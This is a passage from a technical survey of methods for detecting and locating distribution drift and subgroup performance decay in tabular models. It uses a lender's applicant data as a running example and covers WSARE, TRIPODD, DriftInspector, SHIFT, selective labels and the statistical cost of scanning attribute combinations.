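They compared WSARE with three detectors that each track one daily count, either of all cases or of respiratory cases. At one false alarm a month, versions 2.5 and 3.0 detected the release within one to two days. One day was the fastest possible because the data arrived a day late. The single-count detectors, including one that adjusted for weekday and season, were clearly slower at the same false-alarm rate. Version 2.0 also did worse because of seasonal patterns in the data.

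This result is weaker evidence for monitoring combinations than it seems, because the competing detectors followed only one total, whereas a single-attribute monitor follows every value of every attribute. Wong and colleagues tested combinations more directly by limiting the rules to one, two or three values. The limit made no clear difference below one false alarm a month, but above that rate, rules of up to three values did better. Most of WSARE's advantage at low false-alarm rates therefore probably came from checking every attribute against a well-chosen baseline.

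In the one test on a known outbreak, the Israel Center for Disease Control ran WSARE 3.0 on clinic visits from May and June 2004, when influenza B spread through a primary school. Two of the five strongest patterns matched the outbreak, and both combined a diagnosis, an area and the age group 6 to 14. WSARE would have detected the outbreak on its second day. A later review, *Mathematical models and analysis tools for risk assessment of unnatural epidemics*, still lists WSARE among surveillance algorithms, but states that current techniques cannot detect rare but significant outbreaks such as Ebola.

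### Finding the responsible attribute

A scan identifies a pair of attributes, but an engineer may need to know which of the two columns is broken. Kulinski and colleagues, who simulated attacks by shuffling sensor readings, test each feature given all the others. For the lender, this means checking whether applicants with the same region, age, income and other attributes still use the same devices as before. If they don't, the test flags the device column.

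This approach can separate causes that a raw pairwise distance combines. Suppose more applications come from the north, but the mix of devices within each region stays the same. The distance for the region-device pair rises, but a conditional test flags only region.

To run the test, Kulinski and colleagues fit a statistical model to each window and compare the slopes of the two fitted log densities along each feature. One calculation gives the slopes for all the features. On 25 simulated sensors, each test took 0.04 seconds, compared with 2.2 seconds for a method that looked up similar rows.

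In the simulations, an attacker shuffled the readings of one sensor, which left its marginal distribution unchanged. The first column below shows mutual information, which measures how much information the other sensors provide about the attacked one.

| Mutual information | Attacks located by the conditional test | Located attacks as a share of its alarms | Attacks located by separate Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests |
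|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 96% | 93% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 86% | 92% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 55% | 87% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 13% | 61% | 0% |

An attack that breaks the relation between sensors is harder to detect when that relation is weak. When the attacker shuffled three sensors, the test correctly located between 44 and 81 percent of them, depending on the strength and pattern of the relations.

Sometimes it is impossible to tell from the data which column is responsible. If the lender records only region and device and the relation between them changes, the distribution of region given device changes, and so does the distribution of device given region. Only a third attribute related to one of them can help decide between the two. *Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) describes identifying the changed features as particularly challenging when only a correlation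 changes.

Their experiments support this. They altered features in streams of 1,000 rows, trained models to predict when each row had arrived, and used the models to rank the features. A perfect ranking scored 1, and one no better than chance scored 0.5. A small neural network scored 0.95 when they set one feature to zero, but 0.59 when they shuffled its values. A random forest scored 0.84 on the shuffled feature.

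Ordinary change over time is a bigger obstacle in practice. Kulinski and colleagues also simulated attacks on household energy readings, gas-sensor readings and daily COVID-19 deaths. With the usual threshold, the test raised an alarm every time, with or without an attack. When they raised the threshold to allow for normal change over time, the test detected 9 percent of the attacks on the energy data, 2 percent on the gas data and none on the COVID-19 data. After they shuffled the rows to remove the time pattern, it detected 83 to 100 percent of the attacks. A more flexible model raised detection on the unshuffled energy data to 63 percent but hardly helped on the other two datasets.

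### Locating drift through the model's errors

Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, look for features whose contribution to the model's accuracy has changed. Their method, TRIPODD, needs labels for both windows. Let R(S) be the model's average error when it sees only the features in a set S and the rest are set to zero. For each feature k, TRIPODD computes:

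d(k) = max over S of |[R_old(S) − R_old(S + k)] − [R_new(S) − R_new(S + k)]|

Each bracket measures how much adding feature k reduces the error. Because TRIPODD compares this reduction across many sets of other features, it can detect a change in how features interact. It raises an alarm if any feature's d(k) exceeds a threshold obtained by shuffling the two windows together.

In one experiment on artificial data, the correct label at first depended on whether exactly one of two features was "yes", unless a third feature was "yes". The rule then changed so that one of the pair no longer mattered. TRIPODD identified the features involved, but single-attribute tests and the conditional tests of Kulinski and colleagues identified none. On five real datasets, both kinds of test raised an alarm at every new window. Panda and colleagues say this is because the tests are designed to detect any change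 in the inputs, harmful or not.

Panda and colleagues concede that TRIPODD can miss drift caused by a combination of features if no single feature passes its threshold. They consider this a special case, and expect that one or more distinct features will usually cause the drift in tables of meaningful, uncorrelated features. For correlated features, they suggest treating a group as one feature.

The formula limits how easily TRIPODD can miss drift in a combination of features. Suppose the lender adds its ten features one at a time, from none to all. The ten changes in contribution add up to the change in the model's error, minus any change in its error when it is given no features. At least one feature must account for a tenth or more of that total. TRIPODD can still miss the drift if the total is spread thinly over many features, or if the error rises by the same amount whichever features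 the model is given.

### How scans mislead

Coarse bins can hide a change. If under-25s switch to phones while the same number of applicants aged 25 to 39 switch to computers, a scan with a single "under 40" bin misses both changes.

They can also make a change in one attribute look like a change in the relation between two. Suppose 90 percent of under-25s use phones, compared with 50 percent of everyone older. If under-25s grow from 10 to 40 percent of applicants, and those aged 25 to 39 shrink from 40 to 10 percent, the "under 40" share stays at 50 percent. But phone use in that bin rises from 58 to 82 percent, and the odds ratio between age and device rises from 1.4 to 4.6, even though people of a given age use the same devices as before. A Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on exact ages would detect the shift in ages that caused this.

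Missing values and clerical errors produce some of the strongest patterns. Wong and colleagues ran version 3.0 on a year of real emergency-department records from a large American city and got seven significant results. They attributed three to probable clerical errors, because the number of patients recorded as aged 100 to 110 had jumped. In two of those three, the patients' home location was also missing. They dismissed one result as uninteresting and suspected that influenza caused the other three. For the lender, if one failed lookup leaves both income and employer blank, the scan will report a strong new relation between the two. It helps to treat "missing" as its own category and check those cells first.

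New data sources have a similar effect. On the same hospital records, 60 of the 64 alarms from version 2.0 involved the hospital identifier, mostly because two hospitals had started sending data. Each new hospital kept setting off alarms for about a month, until its records entered the baseline. Version 3.0 avoided this by ignoring any hospital with less than a year of data.

Redundant columns can raise several alarms for the same change. If the lender records both region and branch, and each branch serves one region, a change in the combination of region and device will appear again as a change in branch and device. Redundant columns can also distort the result of a conditional test. Because branch predicts region perfectly in both windows, the distribution of region given all the other attributes never changes, and the test can flag only device even if the fault lies in the region and branch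 data. The lender should keep one column from each group of redundant columns.

A change in the mix of days or seasons can change how two attributes are related, even if nothing has changed within each type of day or season. Suppose 80 percent of weekday applicants are northern and 20 percent use phones, while 20 percent of weekend applicants are northern and 80 percent use phones. Region and device are unrelated within each type of day. A window of weekdays therefore has an odds ratio of 1, but a window with equal numbers of weekday and weekend applications has an odds ratio of 0.22.

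Webb and colleagues found a weekly cycle of this kind in airline data. In the first two weeks, the distribution of flights changed sharply from Friday to Saturday and again from Saturday to Sunday, but much less between weekdays. The first week as a whole hardly differed from the second. Using windows of whole weeks would remove a weekly cycle from the lender's comparisons, and using a reference window from the same season would reduce the effect of slower cycles. The shuffles should also move whole days instead of single applications, because applications from the same day may resemble each other.

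## Tracking error in subgroups once labels arrive

Comparing inputs can't show whether applicants with the same attributes still repay as often as before. Once the lender knows who repaid, it can compute the classifier's error rate directly. But an average error rate can also hide changes. Suppose each of the four cells of region and device holds 25 percent of the applications in both windows, and only the error rates change:

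| Group | Earlier error | Later error |
|---|---|---|
| north, phone | 10% | 20% |
| north, computer | 10% | 0% |
| south, phone | 10% | 0% |
| south, computer | 10% | 20% |
| All northern applicants | 10% | 10% |
| All southern applicants | 10% | 10% |
| All phone applicants | 10% | 10% |
| All computer applicants | 10% | 10% |
| Everyone | 10% | 10% |

A lender that tracked overall error and the error for each attribute value separately would see no change, although the classifier now makes twice as many mistakes on half of the applications. Tests on the inputs would also miss the problem, because each combination of attributes makes up the same share of applications as before.

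The argument for tracking error across combinations of attributes comes from fairness auditing. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns et al., 2018) warned that a classifier can be fair to each group defined by one attribute and very unfair to combinations of them. For example, a classifier that approves every black man and every white woman and rejects everyone else may approve half of each race and half of each gender. Unlike this kind of audit, which compares groups at one point in time, a monitor compares each group's current error with its past error.

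Errors will rarely cancel as exactly as they do in the table. When monitoring misses a subgroup, the more likely reason is that the subgroup is small, like the 2 percent of applicants who use the outdated form.

### Checking thousands of subgroups

DriftInspector, a method by Giobergia, Pastor and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts*, tracks the classifier's accuracy in every subgroup above a minimum size. It works in five steps:

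1. Describe each row by a list of attribute values, with numbers such as income grouped into ranges.
2. Find every combination of values whose support in the training data reaches a minimum, such as 1 percent. Adding a value to a combination can never increase its support, so the search can drop all extensions of a combination that is already too rare.
3. Work out which subgroups each new row belongs to.
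4. When labels arrive, count the correct and incorrect predictions in each subgroup, in both windows.
5. Compute a t statistic for the change in each subgroup's accuracy, and raise an alarm if any t exceeds 5.

The number of subgroups grows quickly with the number of attributes. If the lender had ten unrelated yes/no attributes, each split evenly, 26,025 subgroups would have a support of at least 1 percent, counting the whole population as a subgroup.

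Step 3 uses matrix multiplication to avoid checking the subgroups one by one. One matrix has a row for each application and a column for each attribute value, with a 1 wherever the value applies. The other has a row for each subgroup, which splits a weight of 1 equally among the values that define the subgroup, so "north" and "phone" each get ½ in the row for "north and phone". For that subgroup, multiplying the matrices gives a northern phone application ½ + ½ = 1 and a northern computer application ½. Rounding down then turns every incomplete match into 0. Most entries in both matrices are zero, so the program can skip most of the work. Giobergia and colleagues found this at least 100 times faster than running any of the other detectors they tried separately on each subgroup.

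The t statistic in step 5 is:

t = |μ_reference − μ_current| / √(v_reference + v_current)

For a subgroup with c correct and w wrong predictions, μ = (c + 1)/(c + w + 2) estimates its accuracy, and v is the variance of that estimate. The added 1 and 2 keep v above zero even if every prediction in a small subgroup is correct.

Suppose the lender has 1,000 labelled applications in each window of the opening example, 250 per cell. Then t is about 3.1 for the two cells where error doubled and about 5.1 for the two where it fell to zero. DriftInspector would raise an alarm, but only because of the cells that improved. The formula doesn't include the direction of the change, and a fall to zero gives a larger t because error rates close to zero vary less by chance. The cells that got worse would need about 630 labelled applications each, in both windows, for t to reach 5.

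### What the DriftInspector experiments compared

Giobergia and colleagues tested the method on two public datasets. Adult has 48,842 census records, from which a classifier predicts income. CelebA has 205,599 photographs of faces, from which a classifier predicts whether annotators labelled the person attractive. Giobergia and colleagues chose attractiveness as an example of a subjective label and do not endorse predicting it. With a minimum support of 1 percent, the search found 192,099 subgroups in Adult and 26,597 in CelebA.

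In each run, they picked a subgroup at random and created a drift in it, by reversing labels in Adult or blurring images in CelebA. They then compared five batches from before the drift with five from after it. An equal number of runs had no drift. The seven competing detectors all tracked the classifier's performance on the whole dataset. The table shows the three with the highest F1 score on at least one dataset after DriftInspector, where F1 combines the share of drifts detected with the share of alarms that were correct:

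| Detector | F1, Adult | F1, CelebA | Drifts missed, Adult | Drifts missed, CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriftInspector | 0.902 | 0.991 | 15% | 2% |
| DDM | 0.797 | 0.892 | 25% | 12% |
| Page-Hinkley | 0.789 | 0.775 | 26% | 2% |
| HDDM | 0.571 | 0.804 | 46% | 21% |

DriftInspector raised a false alarm in 1.6 percent of the drift-free runs on Adult and in none on CelebA. On CelebA, Page-Hinkley missed as few drifts as DriftInspector but raised false alarms in 57 percent of the drift-free runs.

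The advantage came from small subgroups. When the drift affected at least 10 percent of the data, the detectors that tracked overall performance also found nearly all of it.

These results do not show that monitoring combinations is necessary, because none of the competing detectors tracked the error for single attribute values. Drift injected into one subgroup pushes error in the same direction for every attribute value that defines the subgroup, so the effects do not cancel out within any of those values. Suppose a classifier is 87 percent accurate, each window has about 4,070 rows, as in the Adult experiments, and all labels are reversed in a subgroup with a support of 2 percent. Accuracy falls to 13 percent in that subgroup but by only 1.5 points overall, with a t of about 1.9. For a defining attribute value with a support of 20 percent, accuracy falls by 7.4 points, with a t of about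 4, which would be significant even after a Bonferroni correction for 100 attribute values. Monitoring single values might therefore have found many of the same drifts with far fewer tests.

The threshold of 5 may also need adjusting for other data. Giobergia and colleagues found that it was close to the best value for small subgroups in Adult, one of the datasets in the main comparison. DriftInspector made no mistakes on two of the four artificial datasets where the drift affected all the data, but it raised false alarms in 10 percent of the drift-free runs on the third and 45 percent on the fourth.

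The ranked list of subgroups that comes with an alarm needs some interpretation. In one CelebA run, the blur affected photographs with four particular annotations, 7.5 percent of the test set. That subgroup ranked only 17th, because narrower subgroups inside it had higher t values. Giobergia and colleagues then removed each narrower subgroup unless its t value was at least 5 higher than a broader one's, and the affected subgroup moved up to second.

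### Asking where a model got worse, then why

SHIFT, the subgroup search from *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, has two stages. The first tests whether the model's performance got worse by more than a chosen tolerance in any sufficiently large subgroup. If so, the second looks for the attributes responsible.

For a change in the relation of inputs to labels, the first stage works like this:

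1. Divide the labelled data from both periods into two parts.
2. On one part, train models that predict the classifier's error from the attributes, separately for the old and the new period.
3. Put every input whose predicted error rises by more than the tolerance into a candidate subgroup.
4. On the other part, test whether error in that subgroup really rose by more than the tolerance.

SHIFT chooses a subgroup and tests it on different data, so it does not need to correct for all the subgroups it could have chosen. A related method searches for subgroups where performance got worse because their mix of inputs changed.

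SHIFT's candidate subgroup doesn't have to be a single combination of attribute values. In the opening example, with a tolerance of 5 points, it would ideally contain both northern phone applications and southern computer applications, so the test could pool the evidence from both. DriftInspector has to test them as two separate subgroups, since no single combination of values covers both. But SHIFT finds the pair only if its models learn the interaction between region and device.

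The second stage predicts how each subgroup's error would have changed if only certain attributes had shifted. If the test finds no subgroup whose error rose by more than the predicted change plus the tolerance, SHIFT lists those attributes as a possible explanation. With little data, the test may fail to rule out a wrong explanation, so an expert has to check the list.

In simulations with 8,000 rows from each period, SHIFT detected a change in the relation between inputs and labels in one subgroup in 56 percent of runs, while two kernel tests detected it in 26 and 6 percent. When only the inputs in that subgroup shifted, SHIFT detected the change in 94 percent of runs, the first kernel test in 0 percent and the second in 46 percent. The subgroup consisted of rows with extreme values of one attribute, so these simulations did not test combinations of attributes.

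In one of the study's two cases with real data, a model trained on census data from Nebraska predicted who had public health insurance in Louisiana. Accuracy was 13.7 points lower in Louisiana overall, and 19.4 points lower in a subgroup that contained 50.6 percent of the people there. SHIFT listed demographic attributes as a possible explanation. The researchers then used those attributes to update the model for that subgroup alone, and compared this with retraining it for everyone. AUC, which measures how well a model ranks cases (50 is chance and 100 is perfect), rose from 69.2 to 74.8 with the targeted update and to 73.0 with full retraining, but the uncertainty intervals of the two results overlap.

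In the other case, a model that predicts unplanned hospital readmissions was moved from an academic hospital to one that mainly serves poorer patients. Accuracy fell by 6.1 points on average and by 15.4 points in a subgroup that made up 41.8 percent of the new hospital's patients. SHIFT flagged the number of emergency-department visits, and the researchers found that the two hospitals extracted this number from their records differently. After they corrected the discrepancy, the test no longer found a subgroup with a significant drop in accuracy due to changed inputs.

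Here the subgroup error led to a useful repair, but the fault was in a single column. A check on that column might have found it without labels, although many other columns probably differed between the hospitals. Both cases compare two places, so they don't show how early SHIFT would detect a gradual change at one lender or hospital.

### Explaining a change in predictions

Before the labels arrive, the lender may notice that its classifier predicts more defaults than last month. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) uses the branches of a decision tree to attribute parts of a change in the average prediction to different changes in the mix of applicants.

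Suppose a tree first asks for the region and then, for northern applicants, the device. It predicts a 30 percent risk of default for northern phone applicants and 10 percent for everyone else. In the running example of a shift that preserves both marginals, northern phone applications grow from 25 to 40 percent, and the average predicted risk rises from 15 to 18 percent:

| Share at each branch | Reference | Current | Contribution to the change |
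|---|---|---|---|
| Northern share of all applicants | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Phone share of northern applicants | 50% | 80% | +3 points |

ShapShift computes these contributions as Shapley values by replacing the old shares with the new ones in every possible combination and averaging each share's effect. It uses the phone share of northern applicants rather than the north-phone cell's share of all applicants because cell shares must add up to 100 percent, so changing one would require an arbitrary adjustment to the others.

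For a model made of many trees, ShapShift picks the tree that explains most of the change and reports the rest as unexplained. For a neural network, it first builds a small tree that approximates the model. Bewley and colleagues tested ShapShift on 250 differences between US census datasets from different states and years. With seven branch shares per explanation, the unexplained part averaged less than 6 percent for every type of model.

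ShapShift explains changes in predictions, so it can miss changes in error. In the diagonal example, the error in two cells can double while the inputs and predictions stay the same, so ShapShift would have nothing to explain. Even with labels, the lender would miss the change by applying the same calculation to the average error, because that average stays at 10 percent.

### How long an alarm takes

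A monitor that tracks error over time must balance the speed of its alarms against the number of false ones. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, measured this balance for clinical models using artificial patients. Their monitor tracked one gap, S, between patients with commercial insurance and patients who were uninsured or on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The two groups could differ in the share of ill patients the model flagged and in the share of healthy patients it wrongly flagged, and S was the larger of these two differences.

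The monitor added up the excess from one window to the next, a method called CUSUM:

Cₜ = max(0, Cₜ₋₁ + Sₜ − μ₀ − κ)

Here μ₀ is the average gap in eight baseline windows, and κ = 0.005 is a small allowance for normal variation. A gap that stays slightly too wide eventually pushes C over the threshold, even if no single window looks unusual. Roy and colleagues ran 48 simulations, three for each of 16 diseases, with different random draws. Each window held 1,200 patients, and from window 20 onwards they made the model miss more ill patients in the disadvantaged group.

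| Threshold, in baseline standard deviations | Shifts detected | Average delay when detected | False alarms | Windows per false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 41 of 48 | 1.5 windows | 59 | 10 |
| 6 | 40 of 48 | 2.5 windows | 27 | 21 |
| 8 | 38 of 48 | 2.9 windows | 11 | 52 |

At the middle threshold, the model scored about 3,000 more patients before the average alarm. The delays exclude shifts that the monitor never detected.

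The choice of threshold mattered less than the random draw. At the middle threshold, all 27 false alarms came from one of the three sets of draws, and seven of the eight missed shifts came from another. Roy and colleagues conclude that a threshold tuned on one group of patients may not work on another. The short baseline probably contributed to the differences between draws. With a standard deviation of about 0.05 per window, an average over eight windows has a standard error of about 0.018, more than three times the allowance. If the baseline average is too low, C can keep rising with no change in the model.

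The monitor did not follow combinations, but a separate part of the study measured them at one point in time. The gap, meaning the largest difference between any two groups, was 0.70 across 14 combinations of race and insurance, compared with 0.51 across four insurance types alone. Roy and colleagues did not test whether 0.70 and 0.51 differed significantly. Chance alone would tend to make the gap larger across 14 groups than across four. The smallest combination averaged three patients with the disease, and by their formula, only a gap of at least 1.02 would have been detectable there, although a gap cannot exceed 1.

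### When labels are late or few

For the lender, any delay in the alarm adds to the wait for labels. Default labels can also arrive earlier than repayment labels, because a borrower can default in the third month but the lender can't confirm full repayment until the loan ends. If the lender counted each label as soon as it arrived, recent loans would seem to default far more often than they do. It should compare loans at the same age, for example by the share with a missed payment by six months after the start.

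An early outcome of this kind is a surrogate label. In a clinical example from Dolin and colleagues, readmission within 30 days stands in for readmission within 90 days. They warn that surrogates can add noise and become less reliable over time. If northern phone applicants start to miss early payments but still repay in the end, the surrogate would show a problem that does not exist.

Labels can also arrive later for some subgroups than for others. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) argues that the slowest subgroup to learn about is the one whose share of the population, multiplied by the fraction of its labels that have arrived, is smallest. Suppose northern phone applicants make up 25 percent of applications and 80 percent of their labels have arrived, while applicants using the outdated form make up 2 percent and only 30 percent of their labels have arrived. Out of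 1,000 applications, the lender then has 200 labels for the first group and six for the second.

With few labels, the lender can still test for a change before it knows where to look. Dolin and colleagues suggest comparing the joint distribution of the attributes and whether each prediction was correct between windows. In the diagonal example, with 1,000 labelled applications in each window, a chi-square test on region, device and correctness gives a value of 72, where anything above 14.1 is significant. The test detects the change even though overall accuracy is the same. Dolin and colleagues describe identifying the affected subgroups as an open problem.

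In some fields, an operator can also pay for labels, such as a doctor's review of a scan, and choose which cases to label. *Incremental Uncertainty-aware Performance Monitoring with Active Labeling Intervention* (2025) estimates performance under gradual change and requests labels for the cases that add most to the estimate's uncertainty. The lender can't get repayment outcomes early, but it can combine the labels it has with predictions. Suppose a second model predicts that the classifier is wrong on 12 percent of all northern phone applications. In a random sample of 100 of these applications with labels, the predicted error is 13 percent but the real error is 21 percent. Adding the 8-point difference to the original 12 percent gives a corrected estimate of 20 percent for the whole cell.

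The labelled cases may not be a random sample. People in wealthy areas, for instance, may find it easier to attend the medical appointment that produces the label. The correction then needs weights based on each case's chance of being labelled. *Generalized Prediction-Powered Inference, with Application to Binary Classifier Evaluation* (2026) extends this approach to settings where that chance is unknown and has to be estimated.

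If the lender has no current labels, it can reweight old errors to match the new mix of applications. In the running example, the north-phone cell grows from 25 to 40 percent of applications and its error rate stays at 30 percent, so reweighting correctly predicts an overall error of 15 percent. In the diagonal example, reweighting would wrongly predict 10 percent in every cell, because the mix has not changed. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance without labels commonly assume a fixed relation between inputs and labels.

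Another approach treats disagreement between the predictions of several models as a warning of deterioration. In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) report good results with it on a large hospital dataset. But like any method that ignores labels, it can't detect a change in the labels alone.

### When the model chooses its own labels

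The lender learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) describes the same problem in bail decisions, where a court learns whether a defendant reoffends only if a judge releases them. The decisions that the lender wants to evaluate also determine which labels it gets, so the missing labels are not a random sample.

Suppose the lender has 250 northern phone applicants, approves the 100 its classifier predicts will repay, and ten of those default. The error rate among approved applicants is 10 percent. Nobody knows how many of the other 150 would have repaid. If none would have, the classifier was wrong on 10 of 250 applicants, or 4 percent. If all would have, it was wrong on 160, or 64 percent. *Model Evaluation in the Dark* (2025) discusses optimistic and pessimistic bounds of this kind, and shows that dropping the unlabelled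 cases generally biases the result unless labels are missing completely at random.

The bias can also look like drift. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) simulated models whose use affects which patients receive a label. Monitoring only the labelled patients made the models seem up to 20 percent worse at telling patients apart, enough for a hospital to abandon a model that still worked. Weighting each labelled patient by the inverse of their chance of being labelled recovered the correct performance estimates.

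The same simulations suggest a simpler check, in which the lender compares predicted and actual default rates among approved applicants in each subgroup. If the chance of a label depends only on recorded attributes, the labelled cases are enough to test whether predicted risks match real ones. For example, if the classifier predicts defaults for 5 percent of approved northern phone applicants and 10 percent default, something has probably changed in that subgroup, even though the lender doesn't know how many rejected applicants would have defaulted.

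Both remedies can fail if decisions also depend on unrecorded information, such as a phone call that reassures a loan officer about an applicant. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) points out that standard adjustments could correct the bias if the data included everything that influenced the decision. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) describes a similar problem in predicting heart disease from electrocardiograms, where doctors decide whom to test partly based on clinical information that the model doesn't receive.

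De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the records omit nothing relevant. If the lender rejects every northern phone applicant on a low income, it has no labelled cases from that group to weight. They propose filling in some of the missing labels using cases where human experts consistently agree. For the lender, this could mean treating applicants whom every loan officer would reject as likely defaulters. The lender would then be relying on its officers' judgement in cells where it has no outcomes to check that judgement against.

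The lender could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants it would normally reject. If it approved eight of the 150 rejected northern phone applicants and two repaid, it would estimate that a quarter of the 150 would have repaid. With only eight loans, though, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 3 to 65 percent.

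## What scanning combinations costs in data, false alarms and computation

Suppose the lender expands its records to 50 attributes and divides each into five bins. The number of cells then grows quickly with the size of the combinations:

| Combinations | Tables | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Single attributes | 50 | 250 |
| Pairs | 1,225 | 30,625 |
| Triples | 19,600 | 2,450,000 |

Monitoring more cells makes shifts harder to detect, because the lender needs a stricter threshold to keep false alarms down and each cell holds fewer applications.

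### A stricter threshold and thinner cells

To see what the stricter threshold costs, take a cell that grows from 1 to 2 percent of applications. The normal approximation gives the number of rows n that each window needs to detect this:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (q − p)²

Here p and q are the old and new shares. The value z₁ depends on the significance threshold, and z₂ is 0.84 for 80 percent power. For a rise from 1 to 2 percent, everything after the first bracket comes to 295. A Bonferroni correction changes only z₁:

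| Cells tested | Threshold per cell | z₁ | Rows per window |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.96 | 2,300 |
| 250 | 0.0002 | 3.72 | 6,100 |
| 30,625 | 0.0000016 | 4.79 | 9,400 |
| 2,450,000 | 0.00000002 | 5.61 | 12,300 |

Going from single attributes to pairs means 122 times as many tests, but only about 50 percent more rows. (The approximation gets rough at thresholds this strict, especially for rare cells, where an exact test is safer.)

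Thin cells cost more. With five equal bins, a cell holds 20 percent of applications for a single attribute, 4 percent for a pair of unrelated attributes and 0.8 percent for a triple. The next table shows the rows per window needed to detect the same relative change, a rise of a quarter, in each:

| Change in the cell | 250 cells tested | 30,625 cells tested | 2,450,000 cells tested |
|---|---|---|---|
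| 20% to 25% | 2,900 | 4,400 | 5,800 |
| 4% to 5% | 17,900 | 27,300 | 35,700 |
| 0.8% to 1% | 92,700 | 141,600 | 185,500 |

At any given threshold, the 4 percent cell needs about six times as many rows as the 20 percent cell. A scan of pairs has both smaller cells and a stricter threshold, so it needs 27,300 rows where single-attribute monitoring needs 2,900. Most of the difference comes from the smaller cells.

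That comparison slightly favors the single-attribute tests, because a change confined to one cell looks much smaller in each attribute alone. Suppose the cell for one age band and one income band grows from 4 to 5 percent of applicants, and the extra applicants replace people who were in neither band. Each band then rises only from 20 to 21 percent. Detecting that rise takes about 67,800 rows per window with 250 tests, more than twice what the scan needs. If the cell grows but both bands keep their old shares, the single-attribute tests can't detect the change with any number of rows.

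Using fewer bins saves a lot of data. With three bins per attribute, a pair has nine cells of about 11 percent each, and detecting a rise of a quarter in one of them takes about 8,300 rows instead of 27,300. The saving disappears if the change affects only part of the wider cell.

### Distances that grow without a shift

Sparse cells also distort the total variation distance. Even with no shift, a cell's share differs between two windows by chance, with a standard deviation of √(2p(1 − p)/n). The average size of such a difference, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times the standard deviation. Adding these up over k equal cells and halving the total gives:

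average distance with no shift ≈ √((k − 1)/(πn))

This is roughly √(k/(πn)), where k is the number of cells and n is the number of rows in each window. With 1,000 rows in each window, it is about 0.04 for 5 cells, 0.09 for 25 and 0.20 for 125. The lender would need 6,000 rows in each window to bring the figure for a pair of attributes down to that for a single attribute.

A fixed cut-off can therefore cause many false alarms. With 1,000-row windows, if the lender raised an alarm whenever a pair's distance exceeded 0.10, roughly 200 of the 1,225 pairs would trigger one by chance in every scan. The population stability index has the same problem. For a triple with 125 cells, it averages about 0.25 when nothing has shifted, and 0.25 is the traditional cut-off for rebuilding a model.

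Webb and colleagues estimate each cell's probability by its observed frequency, and note that this takes large samples. A single moment usually provides too little data, so they compare whole days, weeks or months. A lender with few applications would need a longer window, which delays the alarm.

A larger reference window improves precision only up to a point. For comparisons of averages or correlations, precision depends on the effective sample size, n₁n₂/(n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of rows in the two windows. A current window of 1,000 rows and a reference window of 100,000 give about the same precision as two windows of 1,980 rows each. Enlarging the reference window further adds almost nothing, so more precision requires more current data.

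### When few of many pairs have changed

Statisticians have studied a close relative of the pairwise scan for numeric attributes, the comparison of two covariance matrices. A covariance matrix lists how strongly each pair of attributes varies together, along with the variance of each attribute. For 50 attributes it has 1,275 distinct entries. Cai, Liu and Xia (2013), in *Two-Sample Covariance Matrix Testing and Support Recovery*, developed a test for the case in which only a few entries have changed. For each pair of attributes, it computes:

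M = (s₁ − s₂)² / (v₁/n₁ + v₂/n₂)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the covariances in the two windows, and the denominator estimates the variance of their difference. The test uses only the largest M. Cai, Liu and Xia also give a procedure for identifying the entries that differ, which an operator needs after an alarm.

An older test, by Li and Chen, in effect adds up the squared differences across the whole matrix. According to *A Bootstrap Test for Testing the Equality of Two Ultra-high Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, Cai, Liu and Xia found that this test fails when only a few entries have changed.

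A rough calculation shows why. Suppose one of the 1,275 entries changes just enough for the maximum test to detect it 80 percent of the time. Its M then averages about 25. Chance alone would move the sum of all the M values up or down by about 50, so an extra 25 would go unnoticed. Now suppose 200 entries change slightly, each by one standard error. The sum rises by about 200, which the sum test almost always detects, while the maximum test detects the change only about one time in five.

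Chen, Guo and Qiu (2019), in *Multi-level Thresholding Test for High Dimensional Covariance Matrices*, tried to combine the advantages of both approaches by adding up only the values of M that pass a threshold, and repeating this for many thresholds. They designed the test for changes that are rare and faint. They also show that when few entries have changed, the smallest detectable change is proportional to √(log p / n), where p is the number of attributes and n the effective sample size. Going from 50 attributes to 500 gives about a hundred times as many pairs, but at the same n the smallest detectable change grows by only 26 percent. This is the same slow growth as in the Bonferroni calculation.

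The choice between a maximum and a sum also comes up within each pair's table. If only one cell has changed, a chi-square test on all 25 cells needs roughly 60 percent more rows than testing each cell separately, even though the chi-square approach requires correcting for only 1,225 tests instead of 30,625. The chi-square test does better when the change is spread over many cells.

The theory behind these covariance tests assumes independent rows and few extreme values, which is doubtful for a lender's income data. A covariance also rises if incomes become more spread out, even if their relationship to other variables hasn't changed. Correlations avoid this problem. *Large Scale Correlation Screening* (2011) uses Fisher's transformation to estimate the smallest correlation that a screen of many variables can detect, and the same calculation works for a change between windows. With 1,000 rows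 in each window, a test on one pair chosen in advance has 80 percent power to detect a fall in correlation from 0.5 to about 0.40. In a scan of 1,225 pairs, the correlation has to fall to about 0.32 for the same power.

### Choosing a correction

Each attribute appears in 49 pairs, so the tests depend on each other, and the Bonferroni correction can be stricter than necessary.

A threshold based on the highest score in each shuffle, as in the pairwise scan described earlier, accounts for this dependence. If the 50 attributes are unrelated, most pairs carry separate information, and the threshold is close to Bonferroni's. If they are really 25 attributes recorded twice, there are only about 325 different comparisons, but the scan still needs only about an eighth fewer rows than it would with Bonferroni's threshold.

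The number of shuffles matters more. A p-value from 1,000 shuffles can't be lower than about 0.001. If the lender computed a p-value for each of the 30,625 cells, it would need more than 600,000 shuffles to reach the Bonferroni threshold. If it tests only the highest score, it compares one p-value with 0.05, so 1,000 shuffles are enough.

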